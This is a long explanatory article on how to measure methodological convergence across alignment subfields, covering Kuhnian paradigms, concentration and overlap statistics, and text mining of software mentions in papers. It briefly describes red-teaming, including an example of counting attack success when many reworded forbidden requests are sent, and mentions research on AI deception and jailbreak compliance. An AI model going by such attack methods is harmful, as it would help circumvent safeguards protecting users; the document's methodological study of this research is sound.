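# Measuring methodological convergence across the subfields of AI alignment research

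## What methodological convergence is, and the communities being compared

AI alignment research is the study of how to make AI systems do what people intend, including systems that may become more capable than the people who oversee them. Researchers came to the field from machine learning, mathematics, philosophy and neuroscience, and brought their working habits with them. Methodological convergence is an increase in the share of researchers who use the same tools, procedures and standards of success. Researchers hold strong opinions about how much the field has converged, but they have only partial data.

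The field started from a common worry about AI far beyond human ability. *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research* (2025) traces the safety agenda from philosophical writing on this worry by Nick Bostrom and Eliezer Yudkowsky to *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, a 2016 paper that set out five technical problems. A list of problems does not determine how to work on them, and the survey *AI Alignment* (2023) describes many research directions with "a shared goal, as opposed to a shared methodology". In 2025, *Towards Integrated Alignment* was still urging the sub-communities to adopt common terms, conferences and journals. After gathering nearly 200 people in Seoul in July 2026, the safety research organisation FAR.AI concluded in *Seoul Alignment Workshop 2026* (2026) that AI safety needs reliable measurements and enforceable standards, and that current instruments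 fall well short.

### Kuhn's paradigms and the pre-paradigmatic claim

Most discussion of methodological convergence borrows its vocabulary from Thomas Kuhn, the historian of science who wrote *The Structure of Scientific Revolutions* (1962). Kuhn held that in normal periods a science advances because its scientists adhere to a paradigm. One function of a paradigm, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry *Thomas Kuhn*, is to supply puzzles for scientists to solve. Kuhn used the word loosely, sometimes to mean the whole set of theories, methods and values that guides a scientist's daily work. In the sense he came to think most important, a paradigm is an exemplar, a solved problem that later scientists imitate, such as Lavoisier's use of the chemical balance. People who have learned from the same exemplars tend to agree on which questions are good and what would answer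 them.

With that agreement in place, scientists do what Kuhn called normal science. They approach problems as they would a crossword, expecting that an answer exists and knowing roughly what form it will take. As results that don't fit the paradigm accumulate, scientists lose confidence in it, and after a crisis a new paradigm may replace it. Before a field has its first paradigm, competing schools differ in their procedures, theories and even metaphysics. Alignment researchers often call their own field "pre-paradigmatic" in this sense.

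Adam Shimi, an alignment researcher, made the claim more concrete by contrasting alignment research with complexity theory, the branch of computer science that classifies problems by the time or memory needed to solve them. A new complexity theory paper usually offers one of a few types of result, such as an algorithm, a lower bound (a proof that no algorithm can solve a problem with less than a certain amount of time or memory), or a proof that some problem is among the hardest in its class. Anyone with basic training knows what each type is worth and how it bears on the larger project of separating the classes, and the author's name hardly matters. By contrast, Shimi wrote, readers of the Alignment Forum, a website where much alignment research appears, make their best guess at where a new post fits from its author and some keywords, which link it to one of several schools around a particular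 researcher or laboratory.

Research communities can converge on something unhelpful. Shimi feared that adopting a single paradigm too early would constrain the alignment problem wrongly. *Notes on a New Philosophy of Empirical Science* (2011) had already described the whole of AI as a field without a paradigm and, in discussing automated planning, said that defining shared benchmarks had not by itself brought much progress.

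Other researchers doubt that Kuhn's scheme suits alignment at all. One participant in an online discussion of the term objected that Kuhn's account has little empirical support beyond its own case studies, and asked for a study that defines "paradigm" and "normal science" in measurable terms. The same critic pointed out that Kuhn wrote mostly about sciences of discovery, where researchers can disagree about what counts as progress. Alignment researchers want to build a safe and beneficial AI and disagree mainly about how to do it. On this view, interpretability, the study of what happens inside AI models, fits Kuhn's account better than alignment as a whole because its researchers now have capable systems to examine.

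Sharkey (2025), in *Mech interp is not pre-paradigmatic*, goes further and argues that interpretability had a paradigm from the start, inherited from computational neuroscience. The field inherited concepts, such as the idea that a network represents things by patterns spread across many neurons. It also inherited methods, such as switching off parts of a network much as neuroscientists cool or burn parts of a brain. Even its sense of what deserves publication was inherited, since both fields have counted a neuron that responds to one celebrity as a finding. Sharkey sees two "waves" within this paradigm, the second of which entered a crisis around 2025.

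The argument is good, but it depends on the choice of parent field. Sharkey concedes that interpretability could validly be called pre-paradigmatic if it is seen as a branch of machine learning, where it has had to fight for agreed facts and practices. If the label can change while the research stays the same, it is too coarse to settle much, and it is more useful to ask what researchers have come to share.

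### Three things that can converge

Researchers can share artefacts (software, models and datasets), procedures (ways of carrying out an experiment or a proof) and standards of success (criteria for what counts as a result).

Research groups can use the same artefacts and still differ in the rest of their methods. For example, two laboratories might download the same AI model and the same list of forbidden requests. The first sends each request once. The second sends fifty reworded versions and counts the request as a success for the attacker if any one of them works. If the model complies on 2 per cent of tries, independently each time, the first laboratory will report a success rate of about 2 per cent and the second about 64 per cent (one minus 0.98 to the fiftieth power). The laboratories might also define success differently, with one accepting any reply that lacks a refusal and the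 other accepting only instructions that an expert judges usable. A count of shared models and datasets would still record perfect agreement.

Standards can also change while the tool stays the same. During the first of Sharkey's waves, roughly 2012 to 2021, many machine-learning researchers doubted that neural networks had any intelligible structure, so finding some was a contribution in itself. The second wave centred on sparse dictionary learning, a technique that re-expresses a model's internal activity as a combination of a few candidate concepts from a large set. Researchers then began to ask whether the technique helped with practical tasks, a stricter test than the one that had made it popular. The findings were mixed, and in 2025 Google DeepMind's interpretability team published negative results and gave the work lower priority.

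Alignment research has particular difficulty with standards of evidence. Mainstream AI measures progress with public benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks with a scoring rule. Navaie (2026), in *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research*, argues that a safety claim instead needs evidence that dangerous behaviour is absent and a bound on the worst case. If a system scores 99.9 per cent, the 0.1 per cent of cases that failed are then more informative than the score. In a pilot, Navaie coded ten alignment papers. Four reported worst-case or adversarial results, and none cited an independent replication, audit or outside red-team test of its central claim. With only ten papers and one coder, the pilot cannot establish a precise rate, and the 95 per cent interval for independent verification extends to about 28 per cent. Even so, independent checking does not appear to be a common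 standard.

### The five communities

Five communities span most of the range from laboratory-style experiment to prose argument. They are uneven in size and their borders leak.

**Interpretability** researchers study the internals of models. Mechanistic interpretability, the branch most prominent in alignment, explains a model's behaviour in terms of its internal components and tests the explanation by intervening on them. The usual product is an experimental paper on an open-weight model (one whose parameters anyone can download), published on the preprint server arXiv, at a machine-learning conference or workshop, or as a team's progress update on a forum. *Mechanistic?* (Saphra and Wiegreffe, 2024) found that researchers use "mechanistic" in several senses and attributes this to a divide between communities within interpretability.

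In **safety evaluation**, researchers test models for dangerous abilities or unwanted behaviour. This includes red-teaming, where they attack a model to see what it can be made to do. An evaluation paper typically presents a new benchmark or attack, with scores for a list of models. Much of this work appears on arXiv and at conferences, but some appears only in the "system cards" that companies publish with a new model.

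**Scalable oversight** covers methods for weaker judges to supervise AI systems more capable than themselves. In the best-known method, debate, two AI systems argue for opposite answers before a judge. Researchers in this area propose a protocol, then either prove something about it or run an experiment to see how often the judge ends up right. Like evaluators, they publish mainly through arXiv and the machine-learning conferences, but they agree much less on how to measure success. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) set AI agents to work on ten failures, such as deception and compliance with jailbreaks, chosen because public benchmarks for them already existed. The agents' best methods beat those of 28 experienced human researchers. Chen and colleagues contrast this work with scalable oversight, where success is hard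 to judge. If AI systems take over more of the research that can be benchmarked, the areas that already have agreed scores may pull further ahead of those that do not.

**Agent foundations** is mathematical and philosophical work on what agency, goals and abstraction are. A typical paper gives a definition and proves a theorem about it. For example, a paper under review at the new Alignment Journal extends an earlier theorem, that any sufficiently general agent must contain a model of its world, to agents that act at random and see only part of their surroundings. Relaxing the assumptions of a known theorem is very close to what Kuhn called puzzle-solving, which is a reason to doubt that theory is the most pre-paradigmatic part of the field.

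**Conceptual work** proceeds by argument in prose. Researchers draw distinctions, describe how AI might go wrong and question terms that others take for granted. For instance, Conitzer's *Conceptual Research on AI Safety* asks whether researchers move too easily between theories of abstract superintelligence and today's language models. Some of this writing reaches journals and philosophy collections, but much of it stays on forums. One example is *My AGI safety research* (Byrnes, 2026), a December post that bases a research programme on the claim that human intelligence depends on a learning algorithm different from and more powerful than that of language models.

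Venues matter because reviewers enforce standards, and different venues have different reviewers. *An Alignment Journal: Features and Policies* (2026), a plan for the journal just mentioned, says that alignment has no canonical place of publication. It argues that machine-learning conferences favour short-term gains in capability and that forums seldom provide deep expert review except for the most popular posts. In *An Alignment Journal: Coming Soon*, MacKinlay and Riedel (2026) seek theoretical work that deserves more scrutiny than a blog post gets but is unlikely to be accepted by a conference, for example because it improves no benchmark score. They and their colleagues have an obvious interest in finding such a gap. In the comments on that announcement, one of the organisers was wary of speculative philosophy because even a slight perception of softness could hurt a new technical journal.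 Conceptual work may therefore remain on the forums even now that the journal is open for submissions.

### A rough census

Arb Research's *Shallow review of technical AI safety, 2025* is the closest thing to a headcount. It is an annual catalogue that sorts papers and posts into about 70 research agendas. The table gives its figures for the headings closest to the five communities. The last column adds up every heading in the surrounding section, so it includes some neighbouring work.

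| Community | Closest headings, with listed outputs | Whole section |
|---|---|---|
| Interpretability | Sparse coding 44, reverse engineering 33 | 202 |
| Safety evaluation | Red-teaming 57, capability evaluations 34 | 183 |
| Scalable oversight | Debate 6, weak-to-strong generalization 4 | 25 |
| Agent foundations | Agent foundations 10, natural abstractions 10 | 65 |
| Conceptual work | No heading of its own | – |

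Arb Research's review covered the year to 30 November 2025. It gathered every arXiv paper with "AI alignment", "AI safety" or "steerability" in the title or abstract, all papers by about 120 safety researchers, the year's posts on the Alignment Forum and AI posts on the related site LessWrong, and several curated lists. This produced about 3,300 candidate links. A language model filtered them for relevance and suggested an agenda for each, and people then went through the rest by hand. They spent about two hours on each agenda, which is why the review is called "shallow".

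The team kept about 800 links, compared with 300 in 2024 and 200 in 2023. The increase is a poor measure of the field's growth because the team also searched harder. It estimates that the field grows by around 20 per cent a year.

The counts are imprecise for other reasons too. One work can sit under several headings, and the red-teaming list repeats two titles and includes a funder's list of research directions. At least five papers with "debate" in the title appear under headings other than "Debate", so the count of six for that heading is probably too low. Arb Research admits that the review mostly captures "legible work on legible problems", meaning topics one can already write a paper about, so it must undercount agent foundations and conceptual work more than evaluation. The review also contained errors. A reader from AE Studio, a company whose work the review covered, reported that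 all three outputs listed for the company had working links but invented titles, apparently produced by a language model, and that a listed critique did not exist. The reader could not tell how many other entries had the same fault.

No 2026 edition had appeared by early December 2026, though the team has discussed replacing the annual list with a continuously updated one. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) is more recent, but it sets out priorities and does not count outputs.

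The review's deepest limitation for studying convergence is how the team drew its categories. According to its *Methodology* page, an agenda may be defined by similar methods, similar aims or "something sociological about leaders and collaborators". An attempt to derive the categories from the papers with software went badly. So 44 outputs under one heading show that a busy community exists, but not whether its members run their experiments in the same way.

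The relative sizes still show how easily a field-wide figure could mislead. If four in five of the sparse-coding papers used the same model, that community would be close to standardized, yet those 35 or so papers would make up less than 5 per cent of the catalogue. Conversely, interpretability and evaluation together have about six times as many listed outputs as the theory section, so if both settled on common software, a field-wide concentration statistic would rise even if no theorist had changed anything. Theorists may also share definitions and styles of proof that would not show up in a count of software, and communities that download the same models may seldom cite one another. So the question is whether standardization in alignment research is field-wide, with tools, procedures and standards of success common to all five communities, or local to one or two of them.

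## Statistics that can show convergence, and how they mislead

To learn whether standardization is field-wide or local, a researcher can count the tools used in each community's papers. If each paper counts as one use of every tool it employs, then tool i's share of all uses is pᵢ = xᵢ / X, where xᵢ is the number of uses of tool i and X is the total number of uses. The number of different tools is n. The same arithmetic works for models, datasets and benchmarks. The resulting statistics are easy to calculate but also easy to misread, and one of the most popular has the same value for complete agreement as for no agreement.

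### Measures of concentration

The top-k share is the sum of the k largest shares. If three benchmarks account for 40 of a community's 100 uses, its top-three share is 40 per cent. The figure does not show how the other 60 uses are distributed.

The Gini coefficient, which economists use to measure income inequality, takes every tool into account. It adds up the differences in use between all pairs of tools and scales the total:

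G = Σᵢ Σⱼ |xᵢ − xⱼ| / (2nX)

The result is 0 when every tool is used equally often and approaches 1 when one of many tools accounts for nearly all uses.

The sum of squared shares, Σᵢ pᵢ², is the probability that two uses picked at random (with replacement) involve the same tool. Its inverse is the effective number of tools, the number of equally popular tools that would give the same concentration:

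N = 1 / Σᵢ pᵢ²

The table applies these measures to four imaginary communities with ten uses each.

| How the ten uses fall | Top-one share | Gini | Sum of squared shares | Effective number |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7, 1, 1, 1 | 0.70 | 0.45 | 0.52 | 1.9 |
| 5, 5 | 0.50 | 0 | 0.50 | 2 |
| Ten tools, once each | 0.10 | 0 | 0.10 | 10 |
| One tool, ten times | 1.00 | 0 | 1.00 | 1 |

In the community whose uses split 7, 1, 1, 1 across four tools, the most popular tool differs from each of the others by six uses. The differences sum to 36 when every pair is counted in both directions, and dividing by 2 × 4 × 10 gives a Gini of 0.45. The squared shares are 0.49, 0.01, 0.01 and 0.01, which sum to 0.52, so the effective number of tools is 1 / 0.52, or about 1.9.

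All the other communities have a Gini of 0. One uses a single tool, one divides its work evenly between two, and one never uses the same tool twice. The Gini measures how unequally use is spread across tools, and the spread can be equal because everyone shares the same tools or because nobody shares any. This happens with real data too. *LAND* (Cohen and Marcireau, 2026) studied datasets for neuromorphic sensors, devices such as event cameras whose design imitates the nervous system. It reports a Gini of 0 for the period when the field had only one public dataset, although sharing was then as high as it can be.

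One remedy is to include the tools that nobody chose. If the four communities had all picked from the same list of ten tools, the Gini would be 0.90 for the community with a single tool, 0.80 for the one split evenly between two, and still 0 for the one that used each tool once. But this requires a list of the available tools, such as a fixed catalogue, and nobody can list all the software that an interpretability researcher might have used.

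The effective number avoids the problem, since it is 1, 2 and 10 for the three communities with a Gini of 0. But it is almost the same for the 7, 1, 1, 1 split as for the 5, 5 split, even though a newcomer would find an obvious default only in the first.

Two further measures account for individual papers and the long tail of rarely used items. A paper's top-ten overlap is the fraction of its benchmarks that are among the ten most used in the whole collection. A paper that runs four benchmarks, one of them in the top ten, scores 0.25. Averaging this score over papers gives each paper equal weight, whereas a top-k share gives a paper that runs thirty benchmarks thirty times the weight of a paper that runs one.

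The other measure is the number of items used exactly once, which gives an idea of how often researchers build something that nobody else takes up. Even recognition from colleagues does not guarantee reuse. *Open Datasets in Learning Analytics* (2026), a review of research on educational data, found a prize-winning dataset that appeared in only one of the 204 papers it reviewed.

### How pooling hides division

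None of the measures so far depends on which subfield uses which tool. Suppose two subfields each use a tool ten times, choosing between tools A and B. In a divided field, one subfield always uses A and the other always uses B. In an integrated field, both subfields use A and B equally often. The pooled papers contain ten uses of each tool in either case, so the top-one share is always 0.5, the Gini is 0 and the effective number is 2.

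To tell the cases apart, one has to calculate shares separately for each subfield and compare them. If pᵢ is tool i's share in one subfield and qᵢ its share in the other, their overlap is the sum of the smaller shares:

O = Σᵢ min(pᵢ, qᵢ)

In the divided field the smaller share is 0 for both tools, so the overlap is 0. In the integrated field it is 0.5 for both, so the overlap is 1. If one subfield used A for 80 per cent of its work and the other for 30 per cent, the overlap would be 0.3 + 0.2 = 0.5. One minus the overlap is the total variation distance.

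Measuring concentration only within subfields is also misleading, because it makes the divided field look more converged than the integrated one. Each subfield has an effective number of 1 in the divided field, which looks like perfect standardization, and 2 in the integrated field. Ecologists have a similar problem when they count species across several sites, so they separate the average diversity within a site from the differences between sites. We can do the same by dividing the pooled effective number by the effective number within subfields. The result is the number of separate tool-using communities, which is 2 in the divided field and 1 in the integrated one.

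Communities can also become more concentrated and less alike at the same time. Chupilkin (2026), in *Social Influence and the Allocation of Scientific Attention in AI Populations*, gave AI agents the titles and abstracts of 114 economics papers and asked which they would read in full. In five of the ten communities of 100 agents, agents could see how many earlier members had chosen each paper. The mean Gini coefficient, calculated per community and including papers that nobody chose, was 0.753 where agents chose independently and 0.844 where they saw earlier choices. The average overlap between communities of the same kind was lower with that information (0.894) than without it (0.927).

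The agents were copies of one AI model, so we can infer little about human researchers from the size of the effect. But the pattern is the one to look for in alignment research. If interpretability researchers copy one another's choice of model and evaluators copy one another's choice of benchmark, each community will standardize, but the field as a whole may not.

### An audit of satellite-image models

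An audit from another field is a good template for measuring alignment research. In *No One Knows the State of the Art in Geospatial Foundation Models*, Corley, Lehmann and colleagues (2026) reviewed research on large models trained on satellite imagery and then adapted to tasks such as crop or flood mapping. They concluded that nobody could tell from the published papers which model was best.

They started from the papers in earlier surveys, followed citations outward through two scholarly databases, ran keyword searches for older work, and added 26 papers from experts' suggestions and new releases. After screening, they had 152 papers from 2019 to 2025. They worked from the original LaTeX source for 140 of these and converted the other 12 from PDF. Language models extracted each paper's benchmarks, training data, results and releases in two independent passes, and one author checked every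 disagreement against the paper itself. The team also merged different names for the same benchmark. This step is important because a missed alias will usually look like a separate benchmark with a single use.

To validate the extraction, five annotators checked five items of information in each of 37 randomly selected papers. Of their 921 judgments, 822 (89 per cent) agreed with the extraction. Pairs of annotators gave the same verdict on benchmark lists 96 per cent of the time, but on a sampled experimental result only 68 per cent of the time. Most disputes over results were about how to label the experimental protocol rather than the number itself. Checking an extracted answer is easier than finding it afresh, and seeing the answer first may have made the annotators more inclined to agree. Even so, the benchmark counts look reliable, though the comparison of results is less secure because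 it depends on protocol labels.

The 152 papers reported 1,046 evaluations on 401 benchmarks, or 2.6 evaluations per benchmark. The field had no moderately strong core of shared benchmarks, although the Gini coefficient of 0.51 (95 per cent interval 0.47 to 0.55) might suggest one if read alone. The three most popular benchmarks accounted for only 10.6 per cent of evaluations, papers' top-ten overlap averaged 0.27, and 50 of the 143 papers with usable data (35 per cent) used none of the top ten. The inequality measured by the Gini was between benchmarks with a handful of users and those with one or two.

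Corley and colleagues found no sign of improvement. The yearly Gini was stable after 2023, and the number of benchmarks that appeared in only one paper grew from 13 in 2022 to 98 in 2025. That growth is weaker evidence than it looks, because a growing literature will produce more single-use benchmarks even if habits stay the same, and other researchers had little time to adopt a benchmark from 2025. The share of papers that used no top-ten benchmark is stronger evidence. It remained at 29 per cent among the 87 papers from major venues, and rose to 41 per cent among the 70 papers that described their model as a foundation model.

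Training data varied even more than benchmarks. The most popular training dataset appeared in nine papers. Of 126 papers that named their data, 94 used a combination that no other paper used. Counting dataset names would have missed much of this variation, because two papers can share a dataset even if one trains on it alone and the other mixes it with several more.

The audit's most original step was to check whether papers that seemed to run the same experiment got the same result. From 11,488 reported results, the team selected cases where at least two papers scored the same model on the same benchmark, with the same metric, type of evaluation and amount of training data. They excluded generic baselines, and also object-detection benchmarks, where one metric name covers different calculations. For each of the remaining 252 matched results, they subtracted the lowest reported score from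 the highest.

The papers usually agreed closely, with a median difference of 0.1 points. But 47 of the 252 (19 per cent) differed by at least 5 points, and 18 by at least 10. Rerunning an experiment with a different random seed typically changes a score by only about 1 point. One model, CROMA, scored 30.1 in one paper and 62.2 in another on a test of mapping cashew plantations. The papers described the procedure in too little detail for the team to tell whether they had run the same test. *AISafetyBenchExplorer* (2026), a catalogue of safety benchmarks, likewise reports that familiar metric names often have incompatible definitions.

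The low median may also be misleading, because papers often copy baseline scores from earlier papers instead of rerunning the experiments, and a copied score matches its source exactly. Corley and colleagues therefore want every table to mark which baselines the researchers reran. Until papers do this, close agreement may reflect copied scores rather than a shared procedure.

Researchers could apply the same design to each subfield of alignment. Counting would probably be easier than matching, because debate experiments and interpretability case studies rarely produce a score on a public benchmark.

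### Small samples

Many alignment communities, such as debate and agent foundations, are tiny by the standards of this literature, and several of the measures become unreliable with so few papers.

The Gini tends to be too low when there are few items, because its maximum for n items is (n − 1)/n, not 1. The usual correction is to multiply by n/(n − 1), which raises the Gini of the 7, 1, 1, 1 community from 0.45 to 0.60. *Reduced, Reused and Recycled* (Koch, Denton and colleagues, 2021) used this correction in a large study of how machine-learning researchers choose datasets. Its data came from Papers With Code, a public repository that links papers to datasets and tasks such as face recognition, and it treated the researchers working on each task as a community.

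The correction did not remove the problem. Across the 133 larger tasks in the study, the median Gini was 0.72. When Koch and colleagues included all 269 broad tasks, it fell to 0.65, and when they added 1,164 narrow subtasks with a median size of seven, it fell to 0.48. They warned readers not to interpret these lower figures, because the Gini is biased in small samples. Comparing interpretability as a whole with debate could produce the same drop even if both communities had the same habits.

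Overlap has a similar bias, which can be severe. Suppose that two subfields have identical preferences, with every researcher equally likely to pick any of ten tools. If we observe ten uses in each subfield, chance alone will make their counts differ, and the expected overlap is only about 0.5. With 100 uses in each, it rises to about 0.83. An overlap of 0.5 between two small subfields is therefore compatible with identical preferences. A paper's top-ten overlap is biased in the opposite direction. If a subfield has only ten tools, all of them are in the top ten and every paper scores 1.

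A practical solution is to compare samples of equal size. In the experiment with AI agents, the independent communities had made more choices than those that saw earlier choices. Chupilkin therefore drew random subsets of 1,404 choices, the number in the smallest community, from every community and repeated this 2,000 times. The Gini coefficients barely changed, but the average distance between the independent communities rose from 0.073 to 0.087, while the distance between the communities that saw earlier choices stayed at about 0.107. Unequal sample sizes had therefore produced roughly 40 per cent of the apparent gap. For alignment, this would mean drawing samples from the larger subfields that match the size of the smallest, and accepting that some estimates will be too noisy to use.

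### Trends and the age of what is counted

Convergence is a change over time, so a single year's figure cannot show it. A high Gini coefficient might mean that a field is settling on common tools, or that it settled long ago and has begun to fragment.

Koch and colleagues modeled the trend from 2015 to 2020, allowing for the size and age of each task and for lasting differences between tasks. They found that the Gini rose by 0.113, reaching a median of 0.60 in 2020, and that it rose less for tasks that involve language. They found the same trends with a second measure, the entropy of dataset use (how evenly it is spread) divided by its maximum possible value. This is good evidence that concentration grew within task communities, at least until 2020.

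The result also depends on whether each year's count includes all use since release or only recent use. Older items have had longer to accumulate users, so cumulative totals make a field look more settled than its current work is. Cebrian, Kito and Castro Fernandez (2025), in *Emergent evaluation hubs in a decentralizing large language model ecosystem*, scored the influence of language-model benchmarks by their citations and by how many software developers had bookmarked their code. The Gini coefficient was 0.675 with cumulative totals, but between 0.585 and 0.623 when they counted only the most recent one to three years, and three of the top ten benchmarks changed.

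New benchmarks can also lower measured concentration. In a simulation by Cebrian and colleagues, evaluators usually chose an existing benchmark, favouring popular ones, but occasionally published a new one. With almost no new benchmarks, a single one took over. Once about one evaluator in 10,000 created a benchmark, the sum of squared shares fell below 0.2, equivalent to more than five equally popular benchmarks. A decline in concentration may therefore mean that researchers have produced new benchmarks, not that they agree less. In the real data, Cebrian and colleagues estimated that benchmark concentration was falling by about 14 per cent a year, but the uncertainty range included no change.

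An older study, *Mapping global dynamics of benchmark creation and saturation in artificial intelligence* (Ott, Barbosa-Silva and colleagues, 2022), gives a sense of how much a dataset's age matters. It analysed 3,765 language and computer vision benchmarks from Papers With Code, only about half of which had results from three or more points in time. The most popular 10 per cent of language datasets had as many papers as the rest, as did the top 5 per cent of vision datasets. Among datasets whose first results dated from 2018, the equivalent shares were 22 per cent for language and 21 per cent for vision. Popularity was therefore much less uneven among datasets of similar age, though still very uneven.

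Ott and colleagues also compared 20 popular datasets from 2018 with 20 unpopular ones. The popular datasets served more kinds of task, and 35 per cent had their own public leaderboard, while none of the unpopular ones did. The two groups did not clearly differ in how many datasets had started as part of a competition. The comparison cannot show that leaderboards cause adoption, because creators may be more willing to maintain a leaderboard for a promising dataset.

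Missing data limit all studies that rely on Papers With Code. Ott and colleagues inspected 365 papers that cited 20 sampled datasets, found 14 with record-setting results, and estimated that the repository had captured about a third of such results. Because the estimate rests on only 14 papers, the true figure could plausibly be anywhere from 20 to 55 per cent. Koch and colleagues were more reassured by their own check, which found that the repository included 59 per cent of papers from ten leading conferences and that these accounted for 89 per cent of citations to all papers from those conferences. The missing papers are likely to be obscure, so a count that omits them will probably exaggerate how much researchers share.

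### Baselines from machine learning at large

A figure for alignment research is hard to interpret without knowing what is normal in other fields. *Data Processing for Offline Evaluation in Recommender Systems* (2026), a survey of research on systems that suggest products or films, provides one comparison, and the studies above provide others. "Items" in the table are benchmarks for the satellite-image models and datasets for the rest.

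| Field | Papers | Different items | Uses | Uses per item |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Machine-learning tasks, to 2021 | 26,691 | 2,063 | 49,008 | 23.8 |
| Recommender systems | 517 | 270 | 1,497 | 5.5 |
| Satellite-image models | 152 | 401 | 1,046 | 2.6 |
| Learning analytics | 204 | 172 | 286 | 1.7 |

We can't conclude that machine learning as a whole is nine times as standardized as satellite-image modelling, because a larger collection gives each item more chances of reuse, and Koch and colleagues discarded datasets that only their creators had used. The satellite-image Gini of 0.51 should be compared with the machine-learning figure for all years together, 0.72. The median of 0.60 for machine-learning tasks describes a single year, so using it makes the gap look much smaller.

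The share of papers that use the most popular item is a more robust guide, since it doesn't automatically rise with the number of papers. *Not Every Input Needs Everything* (2026) reviewed 2,289 reports on AI routing, in which a system chooses which model or component handles each input. The most common benchmark, a set of school mathematics problems called GSM8K, appeared in 463 reports (20 per cent), and MMLU, a multiple-choice test of academic knowledge, appeared in 18 per cent. The review calls evaluation in this area highly fragmented. Compared with AI routing, an alignment subfield in which half the papers shared a benchmark would be unusually well standardized.

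Measures of overlap between communities also need a baseline. Koch and colleagues measured how often papers on one task used datasets that researchers had created for another. In the median task, these borrowed datasets made up 58 per cent of dataset use. The figure was 72 per cent for computer vision and 27 per cent for language. Alignment researchers who work on language models and share few datasets with neighbouring communities may therefore be following the habits of language research in general.

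Tools can also spread through alignment research because they are spreading throughout AI research. *Multi-Dimensional Knowledge Profiling with Large-Scale Literature Database and Hierarchical Retrieval* (2026) tracked papers from 22 conferences and found that use of GSM8K, MMLU and the mathematics benchmark MATH had risen sharply since 2023. If safety papers adopted these benchmarks at the same rate, they would overlap more with one another without any agreement among safety researchers about how to study safety. Measuring convergence specific to alignment would require subtracting the general trend, or counting tools that few people outside the field have a reason to use.

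## Text mining: extracting software, dataset and method mentions from papers

Counting the tools that alignment researchers use requires finding them in papers first. Bibliographic databases record what a paper cites, but rarely which software its experiments ran on. Text mining finds tools by searching the full text for their names. It now works on millions of papers, but its developers built and tested it mostly on biomedical papers, and it makes many more mistakes in other fields.

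### From a sentence to a count

Suppose an interpretability paper contains this sentence: "We cached GPT-2's activations with TransformerLens [14], though nnsight would also have worked." TransformerLens and nnsight are software libraries for reading and changing a language model's internal values. A good extraction should record that the paper used TransformerLens and only mentioned nnsight.

Text mining starts with obtaining the full text of papers and converting it into a searchable form. *The INRIA DataLake* (Foppiano, Gupta and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that does this daily for HAL, the French national repository of open research. It downloads new and revised papers and uses GROBID to convert the PDFs into structured text. In a trial on about 1.6 million documents, the conversion took a week and the search for software names took two more weeks. Daily operation began on 1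 January 2026, and the system processed about 220,000 documents in its first five weeks, so the number of papers is no longer the obstacle. Foppiano and colleagues did not measure how accurate the results were.

Converting PDFs to text also introduces errors. If a paper prints its reference numbers as superscripts, a mention of TransformerLens may come out as "TransformerLens14", which looks like a version number. Istrate, Li and colleagues (2022), in *A large dataset of software mentions in the biomedical literature*, report strings such as "scikit-learn81", and their curators struggled to tell whether the digits in "Autodock Vina19" were a version or a reference. LaTeX source largely avoids the problem because a separate command marks each citation. Most arXiv papers come with their source, which gives alignment research an advantage over biomedicine here.

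Next, a tagger decides which words belong to a software name. It should pick out "TransformerLens" and "nnsight" and leave "GPT-2" for a separate extractor of AI model names. Many taggers are trained on the corpus that Du, Cohoon and colleagues (2021) introduced in *Softcite dataset*. It contains 4,971 biomedicine and economics papers in which 36 student assistants marked every software mention by hand over two years. Istrate and colleagues used it to train SciBERT, a language model pretrained on scientific text. Researchers can also ask a general-purpose language model to list the software. CORE's *SoFAIR study paper accepted to JCDL2025* (2025) announced the first systematic evaluation of this approach, in which language models extracted names more accurately than earlier techniques.

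Papers can refer to the same tool by many names. Istrate and colleagues found 124 spellings of scikit-learn, a machine-learning library, and 1,361 of the statistics program SPSS. They treated two strings as synonyms if a software registry listed them as such, or if they differed only by an added word like "package" or "Python". Otherwise, they required a spelling similarity of at least 0.97 on the Jaro–Winkler scale, which runs from 0 to 1. They then grouped the synonyms with a clustering algorithm and used the most frequent spelling in each group as the tool's name.

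This rule would merge "TransformerLens" and "Transformer Lens", because their similarity is 0.99. But "transformer_lens", the form that appears in code, scores only 0.89 against "TransformerLens", because the measure is case-sensitive. "EasyTransformer", the library's original name, scores even lower. When curators checked about 5,900 candidate pairs, 95 per cent of the merges were correct, but the method had found only 56 per cent of the true synonyms.

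Missed synonyms make a community look less standardized than it is. If ten papers all use TransformerLens, but six write "TransformerLens", three write "transformer_lens" and one writes "EasyTransformer", the effective number of tools is 1 / (0.36 + 0.09 + 0.01), or about 2.2, when it should be 1. Synonym matching has since improved. *Semantic Centroids and Hierarchical Density-Based Clustering for Cross-Document Software Coreference Resolution* (2026) scored 0.96 to 0.98 out of 1 in a competition to match software names across papers. For a field as small as alignment, a researcher could also write the list of synonyms by hand in an afternoon.

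The next step is to link the merged name to actual software. Istrate and colleagues searched for exact matches in several package indexes and on GitHub. An exact search for "TransformerLens" in the Python package index would miss the package because its name there contains a hyphen. On GitHub, the same search would also return personal copies and any other projects with the same name.

Finally, a classifier uses the surrounding words to identify what the researchers did with the tool. The corpus *SoMeSci* (2021) labels the type of software and the type of mention, and SoFAIR's *software-mentions-models* include separate classifiers for software used, created or shared. In our sentence, "cached … with" marks TransformerLens as used, while nnsight fits none of the three categories. Without this step, a count would include one use of each library.

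### The large corpora and their errors

The best-known product of this pipeline is CZ Software Mentions, a dataset that Istrate and colleagues built at the Chan Zuckerberg Initiative, a philanthropic organisation. It covers about 20 million papers, 2.4 million of which supplied its 1.12 million name strings. The method merged only about 320,000 of these strings into 97,600 tools, although later studies often repeat that it merged all 1.12 million. The rest had no synonym that the method could accept with confidence. Because the merged strings are the common ones, they still account for 78 per cent of the links between papers and software. The ranking is therefore fairly complete at the top but not in the long tail, and a count of tools that only one paper uses would be close to meaningless.

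The *CORD-19 Software Mentions* corpus draws on research about COVID-19 and does not merge variant names, so "excel", "ms excel", "microsoft excel" and "office excel" count as four programs. *The role of software in science* also covers biomedicine, and arranges 11.8 million mentions in a graph that connects each one to its version, developer and purpose. Druskat and Grunske (2025), in *OpenDORS*, collect the web addresses of code repositories from papers instead of software names.

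| Corpus | Papers searched or labelled | Main fields | Mentions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Softcite (by hand) | 4,971 | Biomedicine, economics | 4,093 |
| SoMeSci (by hand) | 1,367 | Biomedicine | 3,756 |
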